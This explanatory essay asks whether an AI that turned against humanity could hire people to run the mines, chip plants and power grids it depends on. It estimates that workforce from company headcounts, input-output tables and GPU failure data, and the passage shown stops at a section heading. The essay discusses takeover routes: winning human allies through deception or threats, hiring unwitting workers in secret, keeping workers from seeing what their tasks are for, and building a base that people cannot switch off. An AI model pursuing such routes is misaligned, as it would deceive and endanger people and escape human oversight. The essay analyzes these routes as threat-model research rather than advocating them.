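# Whether an AI Could Hire the Human Workforce It Depends On

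## What does the hired-labor argument claim?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems, acting against human interests, take control of the world and keep it. Some writers infer that an AI that turned on humanity would soon run out of electricity and chips, because people make, power and repair the hardware it runs on. Others answer with the hired-labor argument, which claims that an AI with money but no robots of its own could pay people to keep running the industrial base it needs, at least until machines could do the work. The industrial base is the mines, factories, chip plants, power systems and repair services that keep AI hardware running and make more of it.

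### The dependence objection

Large AI models run on specialized processors, mostly GPUs, in data centers that need grid power and cooling. People staff the power plants, replace failed servers and repair the cooling pumps, using spare parts that other people make elsewhere. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run consequences of AI, estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years. Replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with steps scattered around the world and only a few important firms at each step.

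AI Impacts bases the dependence objection on these facts. It is responding to a 2022 claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. If that happened in a society like the present one, the AI would lose its power-plant operators and chip engineers, so killing everyone would be a kind of murder-suicide.

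The AI might be able to work out how to do everything itself, but it would have to practice first or else risk its future on skills it had never tried, and people would notice an AI practicing chip manufacture much more easily than one lying about its goals. Good robot hands would not be enough, since most people have good hands and could not run a chip plant. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which workers have from practice and nobody has written down, and outside organizations have found it hard to copy.

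AI Impacts also considers an AI that enslaves the skilled people, or persuades them perfectly, until it has learned what they know. The organization concedes that this could work if all the relevant people cooperate, but thinks their cooperation would be significantly harder to arrange than that of a small, selected group. Hiring is the peaceful version of the same idea and has the same difficulty.

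The objection assumes an AI with long-term goals that depend on its survival. An AI indifferent to its own future would have no reason to hold back. The objection also doesn't show that an AI must control every mine and factory before it acts. Chips last for years, and a grid that served only data centers would need far less fuel. An AI might therefore gamble on building the rest later, especially if it expected people to shut it down or launch a rival in the meantime. One reader of the AI Impacts post made roughly this complaint, saying that the AI obviously needs people for more than zero days and that the interesting question is how many more.

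Few pessimists about AI deny that it would depend on human workers. According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first. The disagreement is over how it could get their help and how long it would need them.

### Self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) gives a reasonably precise definition of the point at which AIs stop depending on human workers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and their physical infrastructure such that, if every human died, the AIs "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". Cotra proposed this milestone as a replacement for the vague one of "artificial general intelligence".

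To meet the definition, the AIs must be able both to survive and to make more copies of themselves. Survival would require robots to maintain the power supply, the chips and the buildings. The AIs might run more copies on the same machines for a while by improving their software, but Cotra expects those gains to run out. They would then have to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings and power sources. The AIs would need the robots as well as the ability to do this work. If people still ran the power plants on the day they all died, an AI that could have operated the plants through robots might have no robots to use. Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition because it ties the milestone to what companies have built.

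Cotra adds two qualifications that leave room for the hired-labor argument. First, an AI might reach self-sufficiency partly by manipulating or coercing people into providing the infrastructure, perhaps in secret. Second, AI systems might take over the world and hold it securely while still depending on people for key physical tasks. So AI systems would need self-sufficiency to survive human extinction, but not to take power.

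In a later conversation, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discussed weaker milestones that fit the second possibility. Lee is a technology journalist who is much more doubtful than Cotra that full self-sufficiency is near. Cotra asked how many people it takes to sustain a given AI population, and whether they would have to be specialists or an AI could direct unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. She guessed that the number today is in the tens of millions. She thinks the danger would be of a different kind if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, because a small group of coerced or willing people might then be enough. Lee agreed that an AI could in theory run a society this way long before robots could replace everyone, but he thought, or at least hoped, that people would not put up with it.

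### Recruits without a headcount

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, described how AIs could recruit human help. He asked whether AIs no more capable than people could defeat humanity. On his assumptions, the computing power that trained the first human-level AI could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google. The copies would have no bodies, but they could earn money and win human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises. The allies would rent servers and acquire property for a base where people could not easily switch the AIs off.

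Karnofsky estimated the number of AIs with some care but hardly considered how many people they would need. A few human allies could sign a lease, but the base he describes also has factories that make robots and military equipment. He did not work out how many people would build and staff those factories, what trades those people would need, or who would supply the factories' suppliers. That was not his question, and he expected humans to have done most of the work of multiplying AIs before any conflict began. But the gap matters to anyone who uses his scenario to answer the dependence objection, because an AI that rents servers would still not control the power stations they rely on.

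Lee pointed to this gap in a comment on his newsletter, Understanding AI. He asked what an AI would do next if it had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million virtual workers. He argued that almost anywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive. Enough workers with the right skills would be hard to find. Recruits would realize they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government. A deserted island would need ports and airports before factories could be built, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small, scattered workshops might produce small arms but not the heavy equipment for a global war.

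A reader of the same newsletter had made the opposite case. A person can earn money from a remote job and use it to hire people in cities they will never visit, so why couldn't an AI? Lee's comment doesn't refute this, but the reader's argument shows only that an AI could get an errand done, while Lee was talking about whole factories. Lee's example of a robot army also favors his side, because the people assembling it would realize what they were building. Someone repairing a substation has no comparable reason for alarm, because the work looks the same whoever ultimately benefits. Lee's point about permits and skills applies to the industrial base better than his point about suspicion does.

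### RAND's four requirements

*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025), an article for Scientific American, described research by Vermeer and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. They tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate, and found that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible.

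An AI would need four things, on their analysis, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

- an objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without people to support it.

Vermeer thought it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, even by accident.

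Getting help from people and surviving without them appear to be separate requirements for an AI, and paying wages could meet only the first. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the underlying RAND report on the pathogen scenario. The AI would need either human assistance or generally capable robots to act in the physical world. It could pay people to help start the plan, but they would then be among the victims. Once the disease had killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

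A month after RAND's report came out, critics replied that an AI might steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do physical work. They also pointed out that conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands, which had some nine million people, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of them, roughly 0.01 percent. The critics argued that an AI that had gained control by similar means could bring about extinction later, at its own pace.

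The first part of this reply is strong, because RAND studied extinction and loss of control is a lower bar. Rotterdam is a weaker guide to the labor problem, since the Germans arrived with an army and did not need to recruit one from the Dutch. The point about hiring is only a suggestion, with no estimate of how many people the AI would hire or what it would hire them to do.

### Bridge, permanent arrangement, or survival after extinction

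"The AI could just hire people" can mean at least three different things, and the evidence bears on them differently.

The hired-labor argument can mean that the AI pays people to run the industrial base only until robots can take over. This is the most common form of the reply and the one that fits Cotra's first qualification. Besides keeping the present machines going, the hired people would have to build the robots or sustain an economy in which somebody else builds them. Hiring people for two years would also be a very different proposal from hiring them for thirty.

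It can also mean a permanent arrangement, in which AIs hold power and people go on doing the physical work. The AIs would not need robots to replace the workers by any deadline, but somebody would have to raise and train the next generation of electricians and chip engineers. The AIs would have a strong reason to keep these people alive, and the workers would have some leverage over them, since a strike could turn off the power.

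The argument can also mean that hired labor would let an AI survive human extinction. This fails by definition, because nobody would be left to hire. An AI might hire people until it became self-sufficient and then kill everyone, but robots would then be what kept it running after the extinction. An AI might also spare a small workforce while killing almost everyone else. That would not be extinction, and wages would be of little use to the workers, because money is useful when other people will sell things for it. With most sellers dead, the AI would have to provide the food, housing and medicine itself, which would require more workers.

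Both the bridge and the permanent arrangement could proceed in secret or in the open. In secret hiring, the people are unwitting workers, who do not know that an AI is their real employer or what the work is for. The main danger to the AI is then discovery, when the authorities or the public learn that an AI acting against human interests is behind the jobs. Lee's objections about permits and informers mostly concern this case. Open hiring avoids that danger, but it requires that governments be unable or unwilling to stop the AI, and that people accept its wages knowing whom they work for. Karnofsky imagined a case in between, in which a base's bid for autonomy is visible but the scale of the threat is unclear, and the base is dangerous enough that governments hesitate to attack it. A scheme could also begin in secret and end in the open, but it would have to survive the change.

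For either version to succeed, several conditions have to hold together:

- The AI can hire the minimum workforce, meaning the smallest number of people who could keep a given AI population running. The count includes those who feed, house and train the others.
- It can keep that workforce going until robots replace it, or indefinitely if they never do.
- It has enough money for wages, materials and equipment throughout, and people go on accepting that money.
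- The workers have the skills, tacit knowledge included, or the AI's instructions can make up for what they lack.
- They do the work properly even when the AI cannot see everything they do.
- Nobody able to stop the AI finds out in time, or those who find out tolerate it.
- Enough workers stay after they learn who employs them, and the AI can replace the ones who leave.

Meeting one condition can make another harder. Hiring more people means more who might talk. Splitting the work into small tasks may keep workers from seeing its purpose, but a technician who does not know what a machine is for will be worse at fixing it. The difficulty depends mostly on how many people the AI needs and for how long. Hiring a skeleton crew for a year, meaning the few people who could keep existing hardware and power running without making replacements, is a different problem from staffing the mines, chip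 plants and power systems for decades.

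## How many people does an AI's hardware depend on?

Cotra presented her figure of tens of millions of workers as a guess. A firmer number would have to come from the companies that make the machines and supply their power. Many of these companies publish how many people they employ, so one can start with a single chip plant and add its suppliers, then their suppliers, although the totals get harder to interpret with each step.

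### Chip plants and toolmakers

A modern chip plant, or fab, employs relatively few people. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, expects its first three fabs in Arizona to provide 6,000 direct jobs, about 2,000 per fab. Most of TSMC's workers are either engineers, who need a college degree, or technicians, who don't, according to Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025).

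In such a plant, an automated system moves most of the wafers from tool to tool, and software decides which batch goes next. Technicians service the tools and replace worn parts. Engineers adjust the process when too many chips on a wafer fail. Other staff look after the ultrapure water, gases, chemicals and filtered air. An AI could plausibly take over much of the engineers' analysis, because the measurements are already on a computer, but it would need a robot or a person in the building to clean a vacuum chamber or replace a valve.

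Two thousand people can run a fab, but setting one up takes more workers. Tom's Hardware's *50% of TSMC's Arizona employees are from Taiwan, despite recent controversies* reports that TSMC had to send more than 1,000 skilled workers from Taiwan to finish its first Arizona plant. When the site had about 2,200 employees, roughly half were still from Taiwan. TSMC also expects its three Arizona fabs to create tens of thousands of construction and supplier jobs.

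TSMC had 90,557 employees across all its sites at the end of 2025. It classed 44,690 as professionals, 24,917 as technicians, 11,368 as assistant engineers or clerical staff, and 9,582 as managers. If AI did everyone's work except the technicians', TSMC would need nearly three-quarters fewer employees. That assumption is extreme, because many engineers work on the tools in person. These figures exclude contractors, including more than 1,800 outside security staff.

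Not all of these people work on AI hardware, either. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, and many of those chips went into phones, cars and household electronics.

The fabs depend on ASML, a Dutch company that makes the lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto wafers. It is the only supplier of the type that the most advanced chips require. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* gives a workforce of more than 44,000 full-time equivalents. The company sold 535 systems that year and bought from 5,100 suppliers. Evertiq (2026) reported that ASML planned in early 2026 to cut about 1,700 positions, mainly in the Netherlands, so the workforce may shrink a little. ASML's assemblers need to be at the factory and its service engineers at the customer's fab, but many of its designers and programmers don't need to be at either. Other companies make the tools that deposit,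 etch and inspect the layers of a chip, and each has its own assembly halls and service crews.

An AI processor needs stacks of fast memory chips beside it, and packaging plants bond the parts together and test them. Technicians there load materials, clear jams and repair the bonding and test machines. Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)* lists 53,000 employees for Micron, one of the main memory makers, and 42,000 for Nvidia, which designs AI processors but has other companies manufacture them.

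TSMC, ASML, Micron and Nvidia together employ about 230,000 people. The number an AI's hardware depends on could be larger or smaller, because this total leaves out the other memory makers, the packaging contractors, most of the toolmakers and everyone's suppliers, but includes many people who design products, sell them or serve customers who have nothing to do with AI.

### Materials, power and data centers

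Company headcounts are much less useful for estimating how many mine workers an AI's hardware depends on. Data centers need a good deal of copper, for example, but the same crews also dig the copper for houses and cars. Drillers, blasters and the mechanics who repair the crushers have to be at the mine, while planners and some equipment operators can work elsewhere.

Between the mine and the fab, refineries and chemical plants turn raw materials into wafers, gases and solvents pure enough for chipmaking. TSMC lists five major suppliers in each of five groups of materials, such as raw wafers, gases and polishing supplies. Workers at those plants take samples, change filters and repair leaks. The plants get their raw materials from other firms.

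The electricity industry employs more people, though again most of their work serves other customers. The American energy sector had about 8.5 million workers in 2024, according to a Department of Energy figure cited in *Goldman Sachs says America's energy sector will need 500,000 more workers* (Burleigh, 2026). The department's definition of energy work includes carmaking, so the number of people who run power stations and the grid is much smaller. Line crews, turbine mechanics and substation technicians have to go to the equipment, but the dispatchers who balance supply and demand can work hundreds of miles away.

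These workers support the chip plants as well as the data centers. TSMC alone uses nearly 10 percent of Taiwan's electricity, according to Focus Taiwan, and none of the utility's staff are on TSMC's payroll.

Data centers need far more people during construction than afterwards. Electricians, pipefitters and crane operators put up the building and install the equipment, and then most of them leave. The permanent staff replace failed servers and cables, test the backup generators and repair the pumps and chillers. Administrators can manage the software from anywhere, so this layer is already fairly close to the arrangement in the hired-labor argument, with remote management and a few workers on site, although it also depends most heavily on all the other layers.

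### Embodied labor

Adding up payrolls doesn't work for a copper mine that also supplies other industries, because it counts either all the miners or none of them, even though only part of their work ends up in AI hardware. A better measure is embodied labor, which is all the work, at every stage of the supply chain, that goes into a product. A miner who spends a tenth of the year digging copper for data centers contributes a tenth of a worker-year.

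Economists estimate embodied labor with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed the method, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics took it up early. *Leontief–BLS Partnership* (2001) describes how a UNIVAC computer, still in the middle of assembly, solved the bureau's table for 1947. The formula is

L = l(I − A)^(-1)y

where:

- y is a column listing the final purchases from each industry, in dollars. Here the purchases would be chips, servers, buildings and so on.
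- A is a square table. The number in row i and column j is the dollars' worth of industry i's output that industry j uses up in making one dollar's worth of its own.
- I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.
- (I − A)^(-1) is the inverse of I − A. Multiplying it by y gives the total output that every industry must produce.
- l is a row listing the worker-years that each industry needs per dollar of output.
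- L is the total embodied labor, in worker-years.

The inverse comes from the rule that each industry must produce enough for final buyers and for the other industries. If x is the column of total outputs, this means x = Ax + y. Solving for x gives (I − A)^(-1)y, and multiplying by l converts output into labor. The inverse also equals I + A + A² + A³ and so on, where each successive term adds the inputs needed one step further up the supply chain.

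Suppose a data center buys $1 million of chips, and chipmaking takes three worker-years per million dollars. The chipmaker spends $300,000 of that million on electrical equipment, an industry that takes five worker-years per million, which adds 1.5. The equipment makers in turn spend a fifth of their revenue on chips. That is another $60,000 of chips and 0.18 worker-years, and those chips require a little more equipment. The sum settles at about 4.8 worker-years, although only three of them are in the plants that made the original order. (The numbers are invented.)

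*Employment multipliers per $1 million in final demand*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, gives figures for American industries based on the bureau's tables. The institute separates the direct jobs in an industry from the jobs at its suppliers. It also estimates induced jobs, which exist because workers in the first two groups spend their wages and pay taxes.

| Industry | Direct jobs | Supplier jobs | Induced jobs |
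|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 2.96 | 2.75 | 2.93 |
| Computers and peripheral equipment | 4.37 | 2.46 | 4.48 |
| Industrial machinery | 2.83 | 4.38 | 4.22 |
| Metal ore mining | 1.17 | 3.73 | 1.81 |
| Electric power | 1.06 | 4.23 | 1.75 |
| Construction | 5.45 | 4.80 | 4.88 |

The power industry directly employs about one person for every $1 million of electricity, and its suppliers employ four more, so counting only the industry's own workers would miss most of the labor involved.

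These figures describe American industries, but much of the AI supply chain is in Asia. They also predate the inflation of the early 2020s, so a million dollars now buys less labor than it does in the table. The underlying government data have had problems too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix* page states that the bureau removed its tables on February 6, 2026, because an error in the value-added data might have made them wrong.

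### A rough check from 2026 spending

A quicker way to estimate the order of magnitude of embodied labor is to divide total spending by the average value added per worker. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it pays other firms for materials and services, and it covers wages, profits, taxes and the wear on equipment. The method works because the value added at every stage of a supply chain adds up to the final price.

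Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expected to make between $720 billion and $740 billion of capital investments in 2026, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, a tally from October 30. Take $725 billion, which is within that range, and suppose the average worker in the supply chain adds $100,000 to $200,000 of value a year:

- $725 billion ÷ $200,000 ≈ 3.6 million worker-years
- $725 billion ÷ $100,000 ≈ 7.3 million worker-years

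The Economic Policy Institute's multipliers give similar results. By these multipliers, $725 billion would support about 4.1 million direct and supplier jobs if the firms spent it all on semiconductors, 5 million if they spent it on computers and 7.4 million if they spent it on construction. The agreement is reassuring but not very strong evidence, since both methods rely on American averages.

High profits make the result too large. TSMC's 2025 revenue was about NT$42 million per employee, or well over a million US dollars. Its average pay and benefits were about $136,000, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*. Some of the difference pays for machines and materials that other people made, but much of it is profit. An AI company may pay more for a chip because it is scarce, but the chip doesn't take more people to make. If a third of the $725 billion were profit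 of this kind, the estimate would fall to between 2.4 million and 4.8 million.

Non-AI spending has the same effect. The total includes $220 billion from Amazon, which also builds warehouses and runs ordinary cloud services. Some of the money buys land, which doesn't have to be manufactured.

Other errors make the estimate too small. It covers only four American firms and leaves out Chinese AI companies, which have their own data centers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the spending of five technology companies at up to $828 billion, which would mean 4.1 million to 8.3 million worker-years on the same assumptions. Workers in poorer countries also tend to add much less value in dollars than American workers. If the average along the chain were $50,000 a year per worker, the $725 billion would represent 14.5 million worker-years.

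Capital spending also leaves out the labor of running the machines, which seems small by comparison, at least for electricity. A data center drawing one gigawatt all year would use about $700 million of electricity at an assumed price of $80 per megawatt-hour. That spending would support about 740 jobs at power companies and 3,000 at their suppliers, based on the institute's multipliers. Ten such data centers would need around 37,000 people, compared with the millions who build and equip the industry.

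Most of those millions of people are working on expansion. The four firms spent 84 percent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, so an AI that only replaced worn-out hardware would need fewer people, and one that only kept the existing machines running would need fewer still. But a self-sufficient AI would have to keep adding hardware.

### Why the minimum workforce could be larger

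Embodied labor is a sensible measure while the ordinary economy continues, because other customers buy the rest of a mine's copper and so pay for the rest of the miners' work. The minimum workforce is the better measure if an AI has to keep the industrial base going with only the people it employs or controls, because those people must then include the farmers who feed the other workers.

The induced jobs in the institute's table give some idea of how much this adds. There are about half as many of them as direct and supplier jobs in semiconductors and construction, and about two-thirds as many in computers. Adding them would raise the estimate from 3.6–7.3 million to roughly 5–12 million. An employer that provided only necessities could manage with fewer workers, since American wages also pay for restaurants and holidays. But the estimate counts only jobs, and children and retired people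 would also need food and housing.

Many plants also can't shrink in proportion to demand. Suppose an AI needs a tenth of the output of a copper mine with 1,000 workers. The embodied labor is 100 worker-years, but 100 people may not be able to operate the mine, because the pumps, access road and crusher need attention however much ore comes out. Similarly, even if demand fell by 90%, a fab would still need clean air and pure water, and power lines would still need repairs after storms. An isolated AI might have to keep most of the 1,000 miners even if much of the copper went unused.

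A permanent workforce would also have to include teachers, because workers leave and their replacements need training. TSMC hired more than 9,200 people in 2025, but its workforce grew by only about 6,700, so roughly 2,500 of the recruits replaced people who had left. Burleigh reports that new power and grid workers often need three to four years of training. American energy apprenticeships took in 45,000 people in 2024, but the industry needs 65,000 a year. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, already worries that Taiwan's low birth rate will leave the chip industry short of engineers and technicians.

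Some changes would reduce the number of people needed. An AI could do much of the design, planning and accounting itself, make a few types of chip instead of TSMC's 12,682 products, and do without advertising and most retail. These reductions could be very large. Nobody knows whether they would outweigh the extra people needed to run half-empty plants and support the workers, because nobody has worked out how far each plant could be simplified.

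### Stross's hundred million

The best-known estimate of the minimum population for a whole civilization comes from Charles Stross, a British science fiction writer who was thinking about colonies on Mars. In a 2010 blog post, he estimated that it would take between 100 million and one billion people to maintain the current level of technology, without necessarily improving it. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) quotes the full range. The upper figure is roughly the combined population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and the industrial parts of China.

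Stross's argument for the lower figure is about specialists. He thought civil aviation alone might need half a million people. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* quotes at length from his argument, including his example of a niche with only 500 experts. Such a niche would have to train 20 new experts each year, as well as their future teachers, and a modern economy has thousands of these niches. He also argued that products that look much as they once did have become harder to make and repair. The crew of an early 19th-century sailing ship could maintain it with the tools on board, but no airline crew could maintain a jet that way.

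Stross's figure of 100 million is a rough estimate, as the title of his post, "Insufficient Data", suggests. He did not add up the specialties or trace a supply chain, and the figure is for total population, including children. More importantly, he was asking about a civilization for people. An AI might not need passenger airlines or most universities, although it would still need to move parts around the world. He also assumed the technology of 2010 and did not allow for an AI doing office work.

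The economist Tyler Cowen, replying on Marginal Revolution, thought the answer depended on who the billion were. His "casual, seat-of-the-pants estimate" was that a billion people mostly from rich countries would be about 15 percent poorer than they are now. Poor countries supply valuable raw materials, and it matters whether their land would be empty and open to settlement or still home to a small, poor population. He thought the number of people needed would be much higher if the world shrank but kept the same proportions of rich and poor.

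In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, the Australian economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2025), pointed out that the rich countries of the OECD made nearly everything a modern economy needed in the second half of the 20th century, apart from some raw materials. Their combined population did not reach a billion until 1980. He also estimated that about 600 million people would be enough on present American trade patterns, but he assumed a US population of 400 million, which is more than 50 million too high. Both figures are populations that would be enough, and the true minimum could be far lower. One reader of his post bet that 500,000 to a million people could support an advanced civilization with the right automation and small-scale production, but gave no calculation.

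Stross's lower figure is therefore weak evidence about an AI's minimum workforce. His point about training is much stronger, and it applies to any AI that needs its chip plants to keep running after their current workers retire.

### Could a few thousand people be enough?

Cotra and Lee disagreed about how few people could sustain an AI population. Cotra asked about one that a thousand unskilled people could sustain, and Lee replied that it would take many more, probably tens of millions. Cotra then explained that she was imagining millions of robots doing most of the physical work and people doing the rest, as they do now in highly automated factories. She asked whether thousands of people could then be enough.

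Lee still said no, because the leftover work is scattered. People log forests, climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl under buildings to connect them. A robot might do 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be there to do the rest. He didn't know whether the number of people needed would be in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

Simple arithmetic supports his claim about today's technology. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least four people working 40 hours each. One round-the-clock post at each of ASML's 5,100 suppliers would need more than 20,000 people. Some of those suppliers don't work at night, and an AI could presumably do without some of them. But ASML is only one of the companies that a fab depends on, and its suppliers have suppliers of their own.

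The argument is weaker against the future that Cotra describes. One crew could visit several mines if the remaining work came up once a month and could wait. An AI could close duplicate factories, keep large stocks of spare parts and move production sites closer together. It could also redesign equipment to suit robots, and Lee himself suggested that clumsy but cheap robots might manage most tasks if machines had bigger knobs. How much human work would remain depends on robotics, and we can't work it out from today's employment figures.

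These estimates support Cotra's guess about the present, or at least make it hard to dismiss. Four firms' spending in 2026 corresponds to several million worker-years, or perhaps 5–12 million including the jobs that support those workers. Including the rest of the industry, and allowing for the difficulty of running plants at partial capacity, could raise the total to tens of millions. The total could also be lower if AI took over most office work, but getting it down to a few thousand would require a very different industrial base from today's.

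Cotra wants to know whether an AI's hardware depends on a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. A million people would be about eleven times TSMC's workforce, spread across many countries and trades, while a thousand would be half the staff of one Arizona fab. An employer might select or coerce a thousand people one by one, but could hardly do so with a million.

### What a proper census would measure

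Cotra called for a map of the AI production stack showing which work is done by people and which by machines. She suggested asking how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. That is a good starting question, but the answer depends on which people die. If ten firms make the same valve, the world could lose any one of them without much trouble, but not necessarily all ten. A census would have to find the smallest group of people who could together keep everything running, for an AI population of a stated size and growth rate.

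The census would also have to count tasks, because people with the same job title can do very different work. TSMC's 24,917 technicians are all in one category, and the annual report doesn't show how many hours they spend with their hands inside a machine and how many at a screen. For each task, the census would need to record where it happens, how often it comes up, how long the plant can run without it, how long it takes to train a replacement, and whether an existing robot could do it. Researchers could get some of this from the companies' maintenance logs and shift schedules, but for a mine or a power grid they would also have to find out how small the operation could get before it stopped working.

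## For how long would an AI need those people?

To hire its workforce, an AI would have to know how many years it will need those people as well as how many it needs today. If it stopped expanding, it would need power and repairs long before it needed new chips, and a small crew might provide both for a while. To grow, or even to replace its chips as they wore out, it would need people to run the rest of the industrial base until robots could.

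### How quickly chips wear out

Suppose that a fixed fraction a of the working chips fails for good each year, and that nobody repairs or replaces them. The fraction still working after t years is

(1 − a)^t

and half are left after ln(0.5)/ln(1 − a) years.

A common value for a is 9 percent, which comes from Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 model. The training ran on up to 16,384 GPUs for 54 days and stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Meta attributed 148 of the stoppages to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the fast memory mounted beside them. Those 220 faults equal 1.3 percent of the number of GPUs, or about 9 percent a year. If each fault had destroyed a GPU, half would be left after about 7.3 years.

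Many of the faults probably didn't destroy anything. A training job runs thousands of GPUs in lockstep, so a memory error in one can halt the rest, but a restart often clears the error. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, separates faults after which the same hardware can keep running from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. At ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large jobs. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, restarting resolved 73 percent. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes ten GPU faults in 55 days on a Korean cluster of 504 new Nvidia B200s. At that rate, a year's faults would equal 13 percent of the number of GPUs, but all ten were kinds that operators normally clear by restarting the program, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server.

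Meta's more recent figures are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused a little under a third of these interruptions. With eight GPUs to a server, such faults would affect about 3.3 percent of GPUs a year. Even if every one destroyed a GPU, it would take about 21 years to lose half of them.

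Records of actual part replacements are harder to find. For *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, a GPU three generations older than the B200, and ran it for a year. They logged 58 incidents and fixed 50 of them with resets. The other eight needed new parts, which they describe as an annual failure rate of 6.25 percent. Five of those parts were CPUs, two were network cards and one was a GPU. One GPU failure is too few to extrapolate from, and the researchers had stress-tested the cards beforehand and rejected the weak ones. Still, the results suggest that an AI could run short of ordinary server parts before it ran short of GPUs.

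The longest record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In the data that *SSH-Net* (2026) analyzes, 4,220 of Titan's 19,319 GPUs, or 22 percent, failed at least once in one of two ways over nearly seven years. At a constant rate, that is about 3.5 percent a year, or somewhat more if some GPUs served for only part of the period. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) reports that both kinds of failure often led operators to replace the GPU.

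Temperature seems to have mattered a good deal. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets from below, and the lowest GPUs lasted longest. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads the survival curves as showing that more than 90 percent of GPUs in the bottom cage were still working after six years, compared with a little over 60 percent of the highest GPUs. An AI that expected no new chips could run its old ones cooler and less intensively than a company does.

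Goedecke also looked into the widespread claim that GPUs last three years at most under heavy use, and traced it to a social media post quoting an anonymous Google architect. Google still runs seven- to eight-year-old AI chips at full utilization, according to analysts quoted by Fortune (2025). Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that companies often retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity. An AI cut off from new chips would not have that reason to retire old ones.

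Some clusters do much worse. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. Here is what different rates would mean if no repair ever came:

| Permanent loss | Half remain after | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% a year | 21 years | 85% | 71% |
| 9% a year | 7.3 years | 62% | 39% |
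| 2% a month | 2.9 years | 30% | 9% |
| 5% a month | 1.1 years | 5% | 0.2% |

IBM's figure covers hardware failures in general, so the bottom two rows are probably too pessimistic for GPUs, but they show how much the vendor's repair staff matter. The top row could be too optimistic for newer chips. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100s. Chips also age, so a failure rate that holds for six years may not hold for twenty.

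### What fails sooner

The minimum crew inside the data center could be very small. Salpekar and colleagues put the failure rate for 100,000 GPUs at one every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. If each failure took a technician an hour (an invented figure), the site would need 560 hours of work a week, which is 14 people working 40 hours each. Most failures would take less time, because software handles the restarts. The hardest cases at Meta were servers that produced wrong numbers without reporting an error. Finding the faulty server took hours to days, but that is mostly work at a screen, which an AI could do itself. The AI could also keep spares. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of a large American research system, projects that bigger systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to absorb GPU failures.

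Outside the server hall, the time limits are much shorter. Power plants must match consumption second by second. Automatic controls correct small mismatches, but if a large plant trips off and nobody restarts it, the others come under more strain and may trip too. Gas plants usually depend on a pipeline with its own compressor stations. Coal plants keep a stockpile that may last weeks or a few months, but somebody has to move the coal. Reactors can go well over a year between refuelings, but their safety systems shut them down if they lose their connection to a working grid. A large unattended grid would probably fail within days or weeks.

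A data center's backup batteries typically last minutes, and its diesel lasts a day or two. If the cooling pumps stop, the servers overheat and shut down within minutes. Large transformers can last for decades, but manufacturers build them to order, and a replacement can take years to arrive. Filters, pump seals and circuit breakers are easier to store, but the supply eventually runs out.

So in the first few years, the AI would depend much more on the people who run the power system than on the people who make chips. The 740 power-company jobs estimated earlier are only a one-gigawatt data center's share of a large industry's workforce. A crew that could keep part of a grid running without the rest of the industry might be much larger.

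### A grid connection or an isolated site

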